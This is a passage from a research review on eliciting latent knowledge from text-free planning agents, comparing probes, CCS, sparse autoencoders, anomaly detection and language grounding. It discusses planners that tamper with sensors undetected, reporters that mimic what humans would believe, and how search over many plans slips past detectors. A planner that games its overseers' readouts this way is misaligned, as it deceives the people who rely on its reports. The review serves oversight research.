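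Human-made datasets may be the most important confound. People photograph things they have names for, usually center them in the picture, and write captions about them. A warehouse robot's camera doesn't select for such things, and much of what it records is floor. Huh and colleagues found that vision models trained with captions aligned better with language models than other vision models did. The frozen encoders in Li and colleagues' study were also trained on photographs taken by people, and one of them learned from captions. Human choices therefore probably make convergence look stronger than it would be between people and a text-free planner.

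### A test that could separate the explanations

A better test could use the simulated room with a diamond, a glass copy and a thief. Researchers would train every planner from scratch on data that the agents gathered themselves, with no human demonstrations.

1. Vary the planners. Three rewards, three bodies, two architectures and three random seeds make 54 planners, which is probably affordable at LeWorldModel's size. The bodies should have different sensors, such as a moving camera, a fixed camera and a depth sensor. Even a model that doesn't predict reward could be affected by it, because reward influences where the agent goes and what it records.
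2. Choose the concepts in advance. The list should include easy ones, such as the diamond's position, and hard ones, such as whether the diamond is real and whether something is blocking the lens. It should also include arbitrary functions of the simulator's state that no human language has a word for. If those translate just as well, the planners are preserving information in general, and the result says little about human concepts.
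3. Test decoding. The researchers fit a probe for each concept in each planner, with the same controls as in the earlier test.
4. Test translation. They fit a map $T$ from planner B's latent states to planner A's, using pairs from the same simulator state, but leave out every episode in which someone swaps or steals the diamond. They then apply A's probe to B's translated states, $g_A(T(z_B))$, and test it on swaps. Shuffled pairs give the baseline, and a probe trained directly on B shows how many labels the translation saves.

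| Result | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| Simple maps carry hard concepts across rewards, bodies and architectures | Translation tools |
| Maps work only between planners with the same body or architecture | Translation tools for each family of planners |
| Every planner encodes the concept, but maps between them fail | Separate probes and labels for each planner |
| A planner encodes the concept only if its reward depends on it | Structured designs that require the planner to represent it |

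The last outcome is quite likely for MuZero-style planners, since value equivalence allows them to drop anything that doesn't affect reward. No translation tool could recover a variable that one of the planners lacks. Models that predict images or embeddings should do better on positions, but the evidence from vision and language is less encouraging about "the diamond is real".

The simulator itself contains human concepts, because somebody programmed the diamond as a separate, named object. Repeating the decoding test on footage from cameras fixed at randomly chosen places would help check whether this affects the results, though somebody would have to label the footage.

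The test should also vary the number of tasks each planner learns, perhaps from one to 100. Huh and colleagues predict that more tasks leave fewer workable representations, so maps between planners should improve as the number grows. This trend would be more informative than the agreement between any two small planners, because planners that displaced language models would be able to do a very wide range of tasks.

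## Tests of methods for eliciting latent knowledge, with and without language

A map between two planners only copies labels that overseers already have, so overseers still need a trustworthy reading of at least one planner. Christiano and colleagues posed this problem for a planning agent, but most experiments since then have used language models. Some methods need only a network's activations and could be applied to a text-free planner with few changes, while others need sentences as input or a model that can write them.

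### Supervised probes and quirky language models

A supervised probe needs activations and correct labels, and a simulator can supply both. It is much less clear whether a probe fitted to cases people can judge will stay correct on cases they can't.

To test this, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned language models on questions with two possible answers. The labels were correct when the prompt contained the name Alice and systematically wrong when it contained Bob. For example, in the addition task, the labels for Bob mark a sum as correct only if its first digit is one too high. They fine-tuned each of eight models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models.

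The main experiment had three steps:

1. Run a quirky model on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt, and record the activations at one layer.
2. Fit a linear probe that predicts the correct answers from those activations.
3. Apply the probe to the hardest quarter of the questions, with Bob in the prompt.

Mallen and colleagues scored each probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random true example above a random false one. A probe trained to predict Bob's wrong answers scored 0.53, and a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The best transferred probe scored 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap between those two scores. It recovered 89% when the questions were no harder than those in training.

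That probe used contrast pairs, which are two copies of a prompt that end in opposite answers. Ordinary logistic regression needs no pairs and still recovered 68%, so probing would lose fairly little on a planner that can't read an appended answer.

Most of the shortfall came from matching rather than recovery. When Mallen and colleagues trained a probe on correct labels for Bob's prompts, it recovered 98% of the gap, so the activations contained nearly all the information. The labels from Alice's prompts fit both the correct answer and the model's output. Some probes in later layers learned the output, while probes in the middle layers usually kept predicting the correct answer.

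Bob's errors are an easy test, though, because they follow simple rules, such as checking whether a sentence contains a negation. A human simulator would have to reproduce what a careful viewer believes. The models had also learned from a lot of mostly correct human text before Mallen and colleagues taught them Bob's errors, usually with light fine-tuning. When they retrained all the weights instead, the best probe's recovery fell from 76% to 69%. A planner has no pretraining on human text, so it represents a fact only if the fact helps it predict or act.

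Supervised probes nevertheless transfer better than any other method here, because researchers have already used them on game-playing agents and learned world models. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used a probe to decode a goal and planned with it. The experiment proposed for the simulated room, which would use labels only for easy cases and a search that optimises the probe's output, has not been run.

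### Contrast-consistent search

Labels for hard cases are what overseers lack, so a method that needs no labels would be valuable. Collin Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS) in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). It turns each question into a statement $x^+$ and its negation $x^-$, and trains a probe $p$ to minimise

$$\big(p(x^+)-(1-p(x^-))\big)^2+\min\big(p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\big)^2.$$

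The first term penalizes the probe when the two probabilities don't add up to about 1, and the second keeps it from answering 0.5 every time. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of $0.01+0.04=0.05$, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. A probe that answers every question backwards can also reach zero loss, so a few labels are needed to decide whether a high output means "true" or "false".

Mallen and colleagues found that CCS recovered 54% of the gap when they fitted it to Alice's easy questions. CCS needs no labels, so it should be possible to fit it to all the questions, but when they did, recovery fell to 15%. Its probes rarely learned to follow the model's output, which is useful, but the method was sensitive to prompt wording. On one model, Mistral 7B, it recovered 67% of the gap with a single prompt format and none of it with a mixture of formats. Ending every prompt with the same question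 about whether the statement was correct brought recovery back to 52%.

CCS in this form doesn't work on a text-free planner. It compares a claim about a situation with the negation of that claim, but a camera image has no negation. An image of an empty pedestal, for example, shows a different situation from an image of a diamond.

### Contrast pairs made from scenes

A simulator could change the situation itself. An engineer would save a state, make two copies that differ in a single fact, and encode both. If $z_i^1$ is the latent state when the diamond is in the room and $z_i^0$ is the latent state when it isn't, the average difference over $n$ pairs is

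$$v=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(z_i^1-z_i^0\big).$$

Pairing removes the effects of everything the two scenes share, as long as those effects add to the diamond's effect rather than interact with it. Suppose the diamond shifts one latent entry by 0.1, while lighting and crates make that entry vary with a standard deviation of 1. The difference in means between 100 random scenes with the diamond and 100 without it would have a standard error of about 0.14, so noise would hide the effect. Subtracting the entry in one paired scene from the entry in the other cancels the effects of lighting and crates.

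The engineer knows which scene contains the diamond, so these pairs are already labeled and the CCS loss is unnecessary. The loss could help if the engineer knew only that exactly one scene in each pair contained the diamond, but any other consistent difference within the pairs, such as the position of the thief's hand, would satisfy it equally well.

Pairs that differ only in whether the diamond is present don't separate the direct translator from the human simulator, because the image changes along with the diamond. Four versions of each scene are better:

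| | Image appears to show the diamond | Image doesn't show it |
|---|---|---|
| Real diamond in the room | Nothing has happened | A photograph of the empty pedestal covers the lens |
| Real diamond gone | A glass copy that looks identical is on the pedestal | The pedestal is empty |

Let $z_{ra}$ be the average latent state, where $r=1$ if the real diamond is present and $a=1$ if the image appears to show it. The direction for the real diamond is then

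$$v_r=\tfrac12\big[(z_{11}-z_{01})+(z_{10}-z_{00})\big],$$

which compares present with absent while holding the appearance fixed. The camera records the same image in both halves of each comparison, so the two latent states can differ only if earlier footage shows evidence of the tampering or the theft, and the planner remembers it. An encoder that processes one image at a time would make $v_r$ zero.

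Resani and Shi's Do-JEPA used controlled pairs for training, the Crafter experiments used them to inspect value functions, and Lin and colleagues' work on chess used them to check a circuit. These experiments come close, but none fitted a probe to the pairs and tested it on cases where appearance and reality differ.

The method seems likely to work for planners in simulation. Using it in a real vault is harder, because nobody can restore a real room to an exact earlier state. The simulator also contains only the forms of tampering that an engineer thought of. A good test would therefore fit $v_r$ on pairs that involve glass copies and photographs over the lens, then check it on a kind of tampering absent from those pairs, such as a replayed video feed.

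### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders look for features without requiring anyone to choose the concepts in advance. They rewrite an activation vector $h$ as a long list of mostly zero features $f$, then rebuild the vector from that list:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h+b_e),\qquad \hat h=W_d f+b_d.$$

Training minimises $\|h-\hat h\|^2+\lambda\|f\|_1$, where a larger $\lambda$ favours fewer active features. Researchers then guess each feature's meaning from the inputs on which it is most active.

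Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, tested this on a language model trained to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt. They found it with sparse autoencoders and with the logit lens, which multiplies an intermediate activation by the model's output matrix to see which words score highly. They describe the setting as a proof of concept. *MechELK* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to larger language models, including Llama-3-70B, as well as to quirky models and to questions that invite common misconceptions.

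The autoencoder doesn't require text, and Lin and colleagues have used a close relative of it on Leela Chess Zero. The logit lens requires an output for every word, so it can't be used without text.

Naming features is harder in a planner than in a language model. A person can label a language model's feature by reading the passages that activate it, but would have to label a planner's from camera frames. The frames for "real diamond" and "diamond-shaped object" could look identical, so a person who labels features from pictures would repeat the human simulator's mistake. In a simulated environment, the recorded state could separate the two. One variable may also be spread over many features, as Joseph and colleagues found for the direction of a moving ball, and the concept may have no feature.

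### Anomaly detection and measurement tampering

An overseer may be able to notice that a prediction came about in an unusual way without having a concept of a fake diamond. In ordinary episodes, the predicted image shows a diamond because one is there. If a fake has replaced the diamond, the image looks the same for a different reason, which could leave a trace in the predictor's activations.

Mallen and colleagues tested a simple detector of this type. They collected the outputs of the probes at every layer into a vector $x$, computed the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of these vectors on Alice's easy questions, and scored new examples by

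$$\sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}.$$

The detector measures how far an example is from the ordinary examples, relative to how much those normally vary. It had no examples of Bob's behaviour, but the best versions separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95. They did less well on datasets where the model had barely learned to behave differently for Bob.

An AUROC of 0.95 is less reassuring when a planner can search through many plans. If the scores of honest and tampering plans follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of honest plans catches about 75% of tampering plans. If the search considers 100 tampering plans, about 25 would go unflagged, and any one of them would let the planner tamper undetected.

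False alarms are a bigger problem for a planner than for a quirky model. Planners are useful partly because they find unusual plans, and a detector trained on ordinary episodes could flag a clever rearrangement of crates as readily as a theft. Its training episodes would need to include many unusual but legitimate plans.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger et al., 2023) presents a more direct version of the vault problem. A model learns to predict several measurements of an outcome, and the detector's training data contain only cases where the measurements are right. The detector must then recognise cases where every measurement looks good but the outcome is bad. The datasets are text, but the measurements could equally come from cameras and door sensors. Roger and colleagues recommend several follow-up projects, including training a policy and measuring success more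 directly. The simulated room with a glass diamond would suit this project. Anomaly detection is worth testing there, even though its success on language models is weak evidence about its false-alarm rate under search.

### Language models that describe activations

Researchers can train a language model to answer any question about an activation, instead of training one probe per concept. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model to accept another model's activations as part of its input. The training data paired activations with questions whose answers were known from the original text. Performance improved consistently as they added more kinds of training data. In one example, the oracle revealed both the secret word and the goal of a model trained to play the hint-giving game.

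*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) improves the conversational training data and feeds in activations from several layers and positions. It also explains that oracles are hard to evaluate because an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text, without using anything else in the activation. A planner's oracle could take the same shortcut by reconstructing the camera image and describing what it shows. It would then be a human simulator and would do well on every ordinary scene.

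*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the language model to report on that model, so it needs no separate oracle. This approach has no counterpart in a system that can't write.

#### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, remove the need for questions with known answers. One network, the verbalizer, turns an activation $h$ into a short text $t$, and another, the reconstructor $R$, tries to turn the text back into the activation. Training minimises

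$$\mathbb E\,\|h-R(t)\|^2.$$

Both networks start as copies of the language model under study. They first learn from summaries that Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote of text passages. At that stage the reconstructions explain about 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations, and further training raises this to between 60 and 80%.

The texts helped researchers audit an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The autoencoder's texts repeatedly described the user's first language as possibly Russian, which led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. They also edited one text to replace a planned rhyme about a rabbit with one about a mouse, then steered the model using the difference between the reconstructions from the original and edited texts. The steering worked about half the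 time.

The training loss of a natural language autoencoder does not require its text to be true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* shows this on Qwen2.5-7B by starting one autoencoder on deliberately false summaries. After training, it explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a normal one, although Claude judged 99.3% of its claims implausible. Even for the normal autoencoder, only 7.6% of claims were plausible, down from 21% before the final stage of training.

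A partial explanation is that the false summaries still quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and that part of the text carries much of the information needed for reconstruction. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 was more accurate, and 64% of its claims about themes and 24% of its claims about details were judged plausible. A preliminary post, *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, claims that a different reward reduces the false statements.

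For a planner, someone would have to attach a separate language model and give it initial descriptions. People or captioning software would probably write them from the camera images, so the descriptions would cover what is visible. The reconstruction loss would then not favour "a real diamond" over "something that looks like a diamond", as long as the reconstructor could decode either phrase.

### Content that a model cannot readily put into words

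Even a language model can use information without having it in a form it can report. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens to find the part of an activation that a model is ready to express in words. For each layer $\ell$ they average the effect of a small change in the activation $h_\ell$ on the final layer:

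$$J_\ell=\mathbb E\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right].$$

Multiplying $J_\ell h_\ell$ by the output matrix gives each word in the vocabulary a score. The average covers 1,000 prompts and later positions in the text, so the scores identify words that the model could output in many contexts, not only the next word.

The verbalizable part never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations, and when Gurnee and colleagues built vectors for particular concepts, about 93% of each vector's variance lay outside it. Yet this part had far more influence than the rest on what the model reported. The researchers asked a model to think of something, such as a sport, and then swapped the representation of that item for that of another item of the same kind. Swapping the verbalizable part put the new item among the five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while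 an equally large swap of the rest did so in only 5%.

Another experiment used passages with fixed-width lines. When the model continued a passage, it broke the line at about the right place, but no number appeared in the lens. Replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties did not move the break. When the prompt asked for the line's length, numbers did appear, and the same replacement changed the answer from 46 to 65.

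Every part of a text-free planner's latent state is like the unspoken line length. The planner can use the information, but training never gave it a reason to put that information in a form suited to reporting, and no question would bring it out. One could replace the lens's vocabulary with the planner's own outputs and find which latent directions lead to "turn left" or a higher reward. But no output is labelled "the diamond is real", so we would learn more about what the agent will do than about what is in the room.

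People may still have words for content outside the verbalizable part. They can describe a line's length, for example, and a probe trained with labels might read it. The lens also misses concepts without a single-word name, and Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that monitoring its output would catch every bad plan. Their experiments used Claude models, though Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. Concepts that people have no words for are a separate problem. Schut and colleagues taught AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters through examples, which doesn't require the system to produce language.

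### Can a reporter always find an interpretation that fits?

A reporter can match every label and still misread the network. In logic, any consistent set of sentences has some interpretation that makes all of them true. If the sentences are the teacher's answers and the words can refer to any part of the network, a flexible enough reporter might connect "diamond" to the network's representation of eggs and adjust the meanings of the other words to fit. Training wouldn't correct this, because the only feedback comes from the teacher, whose answers the reporter already matches.

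More labels rule out many of these scrambled dictionaries. But a reporter could also learn a general procedure for working out what the teacher would say and then constructing an interpretation that makes it true. This reporter would count as a consistent translator but be no more useful than a human simulator. The autoencoder trained on false summaries shows a milder form of the problem, since its text satisfied the training objective almost as well as the normal autoencoder's.

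One reply is to limit the reporter's flexibility. LeWorldModel's latent state has 192 numbers, so a linear probe with a threshold can fit any labelling of up to 193 typical frames, including a random one. With 1,000 frames, the chance that it could fit random labels perfectly is less than one in $10^{80}$. A simple probe that succeeds on 1,000 varied frames has therefore found a real pattern. But "what the camera appears to show" is also a real pattern, so limiting flexibility rules out arbitrary labellings but not the human simulator.

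The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* lists other proposed restrictions, including penalising reporters that depend on too many parts of the predictor, requiring their answers to change continuously, and rewarding them for being useful to another AI. The Center grouped the proposals by their counterexamples, which suggests that none is sufficient in the worst case.

Interventions, such as Lin and colleagues' deletion of a chess network's pawn feature, give a stronger reply because the network's response to the edit is a second source of feedback. A dictionary that confused diamonds with eggs would fail such a test, because editing what it labels "diamond" would change the network's predictions about eggs. To rule out the human simulator as well, the test must include a later event that depends on the real diamond, such as a jeweller examining it.

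Researchers could also save many checkpoints while training a planner, identify a concept in the network while it is still simple, and track that concept as the network becomes more complicated. This could fail if the network reorganises its concepts abruptly. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* avoids the translation problem by having a system express its latent variables in natural language from the start, but that system is not text-free.

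### Likely transfer to a text-free planner

| Method | Required inputs | Evidence outside language models | Likely transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised probes | Activations and labels | Othello, chess, Sokoban and learned world models | High, but untested on hidden tampering under search |
| CCS | Statements and their negations | Mallen and colleagues tested it only on language models | Very low in its original form |
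| Paired scenes | A simulator that can restore a state and change one fact | Related uses in Do-JEPA, Crafter and chess | High in simulation, uncertain with real cameras |
| Sparse autoencoders | Many activations and a way to name features | A close relative in Leela Chess Zero | High for finding features, moderate for naming them |
| Anomaly detection | Activations from varied, trusted episodes | Mallen and colleagues tested it only on language models | Moderate, with many false alarms on novel plans |
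| Logit and Jacobian lenses | An output for each word | Neither applies without a vocabulary | Very low |
| Activation oracles | A language model that accepts the activations, and questions with known answers | Karvonen and colleagues studied language-model activations | Low without a separate source of labelled scenes |
| Natural language autoencoders | A target that is a language model, and written summaries | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied language-model activations | Low, with a high risk of false descriptions |

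## Systems that connect a planner's latent state to language

The elicitation methods that transfer worst to a text-free planner all depend on language, so one response is to add language to the planner. Engineers already train planners together with language models or connect the two, mostly because typing an instruction is easier than providing an image of the desired outcome. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Grounded World Model* that V-JEPA 2's planner needs two intermediate images as well as a final one to pick up an object and put it down elsewhere. Current designs use language to set the goal, include it among the observations the model predicts, or let a language model read or write the latent state.

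### Language that sets the goal

Barbeau, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning*, train a single network, LAGO, to predict the next latent state from the current one and an action. The same network also takes a latent state, an instruction and a number $\rho$ between 0 and 1, and predicts the latent state the agent should reach after completing that fraction of the remaining task. If a demonstration has ten steps left, the training target for $\rho=0.5$ is the state five steps later. Both predictions are trained with the same squared-error loss. The second requires expert demonstrations with written instructions (10,000 in these experiments), but not the expert's actions.

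To plan, LAGO predicts subgoals $z_1,\dots,z_5$ at $\rho=0.2,0.4,\dots,1$ and searches for actions whose predicted path passes close to each one. The cost is approximately

$$J=\sum_{k=1}^{5}\lambda^k\min_h\|\hat z_h-z_k\|^2,$$

where $h$ runs over the steps of the path and $\lambda\le1$ gives distant subgoals less weight. Only the closest approach to each subgoal counts, so the path can curve around obstacles. LAGO predicts new subgoals at every planning step.

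Barbeau and colleagues tested this in a grid world where stepping into water is irreversible. With the target ten steps away, LAGO succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 30% for a policy that imitated the same demonstrations. At longer distances LAGO did noticeably worse than a version with perfect subgoals, so translating the instruction was the main weakness. The imitation policy did better than LAGO when a robot arm had to move a cube a long way.

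LAGO's encoder is a frozen image network, so the instructions don't affect how the latent state represents the scene. LAGO learns a map from sentences to points in $Z$, the opposite direction from $g$. An overseer can use this map to tell the planner what to do, but not to find out what the planner's latent state represents.

Li and colleagues come closer to supplying $g$. Their planner predicts futures in the latent space of a video-language model already trained to match videos with descriptions. That model's frozen readout turns the predicted future and the instruction into vectors, and the planner chooses the plan that makes the two vectors most similar. The score therefore has the form $U(g(\hat z))$. Training the world model requires no language labels.

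The planner completed 87% of 288 tasks with unfamiliar images and instructions, choosing among 12 recorded motions each time. Ten vision-language-action models, which are pretrained vision-language models fine-tuned to output robot actions, averaged 22%. But the planner's success depends heavily on the video-language model. Even when the planner used the real future instead of the predicted one, its success rate was 93% with the chosen model, 33% with a smaller version and 0% with another type of video encoder.

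### Language among the predicted observations

Dynalang, the agent in *Learning to Model the World with Language* (2023), extends DreamerV3 to receive and predict both text and images. It needs no separate labels to connect words with situations, as *World Models* explains. If someone says that the plates are in the kitchen and the camera later shows plates there, linking the two reduces its prediction error. Dynalang learned to use several types of language in four environments, while agents without a world model had trouble as the language became harder to predict. Training it on text alone also improved its later learning from experience.

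*VL-JEPA* (2025) predicts the embedding of a written answer to a question about a video, then decodes that embedding into words. Unlike LAGO's frozen encoder, Dynalang's latent state has to support predictions about language from the start, so it could represent facts the camera can't show. For example, if people often mention that a vase has been glued together, the latent state has to represent the repair in some way to predict their words.

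### A language model that reads the latent state

In *From Foresight to Forethought*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2025) attached the language model Llama-3.2 to a DreamerV3 world model trained on a robot arm. The world model predicts 64 latent states for each of six candidate plans. A linear layer converts a sample of these states into inputs for the language model, which describes what would happen and then chooses a plan. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the language model on descriptions they wrote by hand, but kept the world model frozen.

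The descriptions were correct for 87% of test cases with a cup and 75% with a bag of chips. Using latent states from what really happened, instead of predicted ones, raised these figures only to 92% and 77%. GPT-4o did much worse than this system when it described pictures decoded from the predictions, with 36% and 33% correct.

The words were most useful when the instruction changed. In the cup task, for instance, the new instruction was that the handle was covered in oil, so the robot should hold the rim.

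| Method | Success with familiar instructions (cup, bag, fork) | Success with new instructions (cup, bag, fork) |
|---|---|---|
| Original robot policy | 30%, 20%, 10% | 50%, 40%, 30% |
| Classifier that reads latent states without words | 80%, 70%, 70% | 0%, 10%, 20% |
| Language model that describes latent states | 80%, 70%, 70% | 80%, 70%, 60% |

Each figure comes from only 20 trials, but the gap between the last two rows is large. The classifier had learned which outcomes were good for the original instruction, while the language model could apply prior knowledge about oil.

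Vision-language-action models combine the two systems more closely by producing actions from the language model's activations. Most do not search over predicted futures, so they provide evidence about how learning to act affects language, but not about planning.

### How grounding could help

Grounding supplies pairs of situations and words from which a system can learn to match its variables with human concepts. In *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves*, Strohm, Wagner and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on 40,000 simulated scenes to turn sentences such as "The red object is at the green zone" into latent goals for a LeWorldModel planner. With these goals, the planner reached the named zone in 84% of navigation trials, compared with 100% for a planner given a picture of the goal.

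They then checked whether the network had learned the colours or only where targets usually are. When they swapped the named zone with one of another colour, the planner still finished closer to the named zone in all 300 episodes, which is good evidence that it had learned the colours. However, the simulator generated every sentence from its own state, so the labels were always true, unlike human captions.

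Grounding may also pull the latent space towards human categories, but only if the language loss changes the encoder. *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (Dalal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) studied this by training a vision-language-action model to predict a word for the direction of each movement, such as "left", while keeping its activations close to those of the original vision-language model. The model averaged 71.9% success on altered versions of its training tasks, compared with 61.0% for ordinary imitation training.

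As a control, Dalal and colleagues shuffled the six direction words, so that "right" stood for forward, and success was only 61.4%. With unrelated words such as "purple", it was 63.3%. The model still had to distinguish the same six directions, so most of the benefit must have come from the meanings it had already learned for the direction words. Vision and language models already tend to agree on coarse categories, so such training may matter most for finer ones.

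### What human descriptions leave out

Training on human captions can produce a human simulator, a network that reports what a careful viewer would believe. Wu and colleagues wrote their descriptions for recorded footage, so such a network would fit them all. Li and colleagues' readout, which also learned from descriptions, gives a real diamond and a perfect fake the same score if both lead to the same predicted latent state.

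Predicting speech has the same problem. Suppose people comment on 1,000 attempted robberies, and in ten of them a fake fools everyone. In those ten cases, the best prediction is that people will say the diamond is safe. Dynalang's latent state could still represent the fake if the fake affected later events, but no comments would be linked to that part of the state.

Other variables remain unnamed because nobody thinks to mention them. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) describes words as noisy and partial observations of the world's state. Their omissions are systematic. People rarely mention that a cup has no crack or that a shelf is still attached to the wall. A planner could represent both facts without learning to connect them to words, so finding them in its latent state would still require labelled probes.

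### When the latent state drifts away from the words

Further training can break an initially correct connection between latent state and language. Suppose a readout uses one direction in the latent space to report whether "the cup is upright", and training then rotates the representation so that the direction encoding this fact is 60 degrees away. If the latent entries are independent and have equal variance, the old readout's correlation with the fact falls from 1 to $\cos 60^\circ=0.5$. A new probe could read the fact perfectly, but the old readout would keep producing fluent sentences about the cup despite the weaker correlation.

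Researchers have measured related changes in vision-language-action models:

- Ability to answer questions: Dalal and colleagues report that ordinary imitation training destroyed 94% of a model's accuracy on questions about images within 10,000 steps. Their own method preserved about 65% of the original accuracy.
- Recognition of named symbols: Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Blind Your VLA*, compared the robot model OpenVLA with the vision-language model it came from. OpenVLA did much worse in nearly every category, especially traffic signs, arrows and weather icons, but colour recognition survived.
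- Alignment between actions and instructions: Xu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations*, measured how well small networks could match a model's activations with the correct instruction. Accuracy started at 62.74%, fell sharply, recovered partly and then fell again, while success on familiar tasks kept rising.

Kachaev and colleagues suggest that colour survived because robots need it to act. But in one of Dalal and colleagues' tests, a robot trained to pick up a green mug still took the green one in 90% of trials when told to take the pink one. The two results are compatible, because a robot that only ever fetches a green mug can do so without using the colour word.

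These studies measure slightly different things. Kachaev and colleagues tested the original model by asking questions and OpenVLA by having it place a carrot on the right symbol, so the gap they found may partly reflect OpenVLA's difficulty acting on what it recognises. Xu and colleagues fitted new matching networks at every checkpoint, which shows whether the information is still accessible but not whether a network fitted earlier would still work. The second question matters more to an overseer who relies on a captioning system trained months earlier.

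Xu and colleagues also found that success on unfamiliar tasks closely followed alignment. Ranking six checkpoints by success and by alignment gave almost the same order, with only one pair of neighbours swapped (rank correlation 0.943). All six came from one training run, so this evidence is suggestive at best. If the pattern holds more widely, developers would have a commercial reason to prevent drift. But preserving the old representation can interfere with learning to act. *FiberTune* (2026) reports that keeping a model's visual features close to a frozen teacher's improved success on one robot benchmark and reduced it on another.

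All these measurements come from imitation learning. Reinforcement learning might cause more drift because it rewards any behaviour that works, whether or not it resembles a demonstration. *VLA-RFT* (2025) fine-tunes a vision-language-action model by reinforcement learning inside a learned world model and reports gains in success and robustness after fewer than 400 steps. Testing an unchanged language readout before and after those steps would be an inexpensive way to measure the drift.

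LAGO and the planner of Li and colleagues freeze the encoder, which prevents this type of drift. However, the readout may still fail on the unusual latent states that search produces, and a frozen encoder can't learn anything new about the robot's surroundings.

### A household robot told not to break anything

Consider a robot that plans with a learned world model and receives the instruction "clear the table and don't break anything".

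Recovery comes first, because the latent state has to encode breakage and might easily fail to. Strohm and colleagues found that LeWorldModel succeeded in only 3 of 1,200 trials in an environment where small objects rarely move. Its latent state contained so little about the robot's position that a probe predicted that position about as well as always guessing the average. Adding a loss for predicting the action from two consecutive latent states raised the success rate to 35% and made the positions readable. But a hairline crack in a cup gives little information about which action the robot took, so the added loss might not make the latent state encode the crack.

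For matching, the robot needs the human meaning of "break". Cracking eggs for breakfast is fine, while a phone can be broken without looking any different. In Wu and colleagues' bag task, the instruction asked the robot to avoid crushing the chips, but the descriptions covered how the gripper held the bag, since nobody could see inside. Gripping the edge is a good proxy for intact chips, but it fails if the bag is dropped. Negative instructions also don't fit designs that turn a sentence into one latent goal, because countless different kitchen states have nothing broken in them.

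The third requirement is robustness under search. Suppose one plan in 20 clears the table faster by breaking something, and the readout misses 2% of these plans, independently of one another. Each candidate then has a 0.1% chance of being both destructive and undetected. With six candidates, as in Wu and colleagues' system, the chance that at least one destructive plan goes undetected is about 0.6%. With 1,000 candidates it is about 63%, and a planner that selects for speed would tend to choose that plan.

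Existing experiments barely test this. Li and colleagues searched over pushing movements, and the robot moved the named cube at least 3 cm without disturbing unrelated objects in 51% of trials. The other trials could include ones where the cube didn't move far enough as well as ones with collisions, so this figure doesn't give the rate of accidental damage.

### Telling whether grounding solves the problem or hides it

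An experiment could settle much of this by turning the simulated room from the earlier tests into a kitchen where the simulator records every breakage. Researchers would train the language readout once, keep it fixed, and compare its reports with the simulator's records as they trained the planner further and gave it more time to search.

| Test | Grounding keeps the problem tractable | Grounding hides the problem |
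|---|---|---|
| The robot turns a cracked vase so that the crack faces the wall | Reports mention the crack | Reports describe the vase as intact |
| Reinforcement learning continues after grounding | The fixed readout stays as accurate as a newly trained one | The fixed readout gives equally fluent but less accurate reports |
| Researchers ask about damage that no caption mentioned | A few labels are enough to find the variable | The variable is missing or needs about as many labels as in a text-free planner |
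| Researchers edit the latent variable labelled "fragile" | The robot's words and its handling of the object both change | Only the words change |
| The number of candidate plans rises from 6 to 10,000 | Reported and actual breakages stay close | Reported breakages fall while actual breakages rise |

The vase test needs earlier footage of the crack or a later event that reveals it, such as water leaking out. Without either, an incorrect report would reflect a failure to infer the crack rather than dishonesty.

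## Forecasts and industry evidence on planning agents replacing language models

A household robot whose planner has a language readout is only one way for planning agents to reach the frontier of AI. Three outcomes would give the four research bets quite different values:

- Replacement: the most capable general system plans in a latent state that it learned without text. This is displacement in full, and all four bets apply, because overseers have no words to start from.
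- Hybrid: a language model sets goals for a world model or reads its latent state. Overseers can ask questions, so the bets matter mostly for facts that captions leave out.
- Designed successor: language models do most of the research behind the next architecture. Nobody knows whether that architecture would have slots, or even a separate latent state, so work tied to one design could go to waste. Testbeds with a known true state would keep more of their value.

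### The case for displacement

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, is the best-known advocate of replacement. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports the case he made in Paris in July 2026. Language models handle sequences of symbols well, so they pass exams, but in his view a small child who simply looks around picks up more about how the world works than any chatbot can get from reading the internet. In talks, LeCun has backed this with arithmetic. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and if the eyes pass on 2 megabytes a second, the total is

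$$16{,}000\times3{,}600\times(2\times10^6)\approx10^{14}\text{ bytes},$$

which is comparable to the text in a very large training set.

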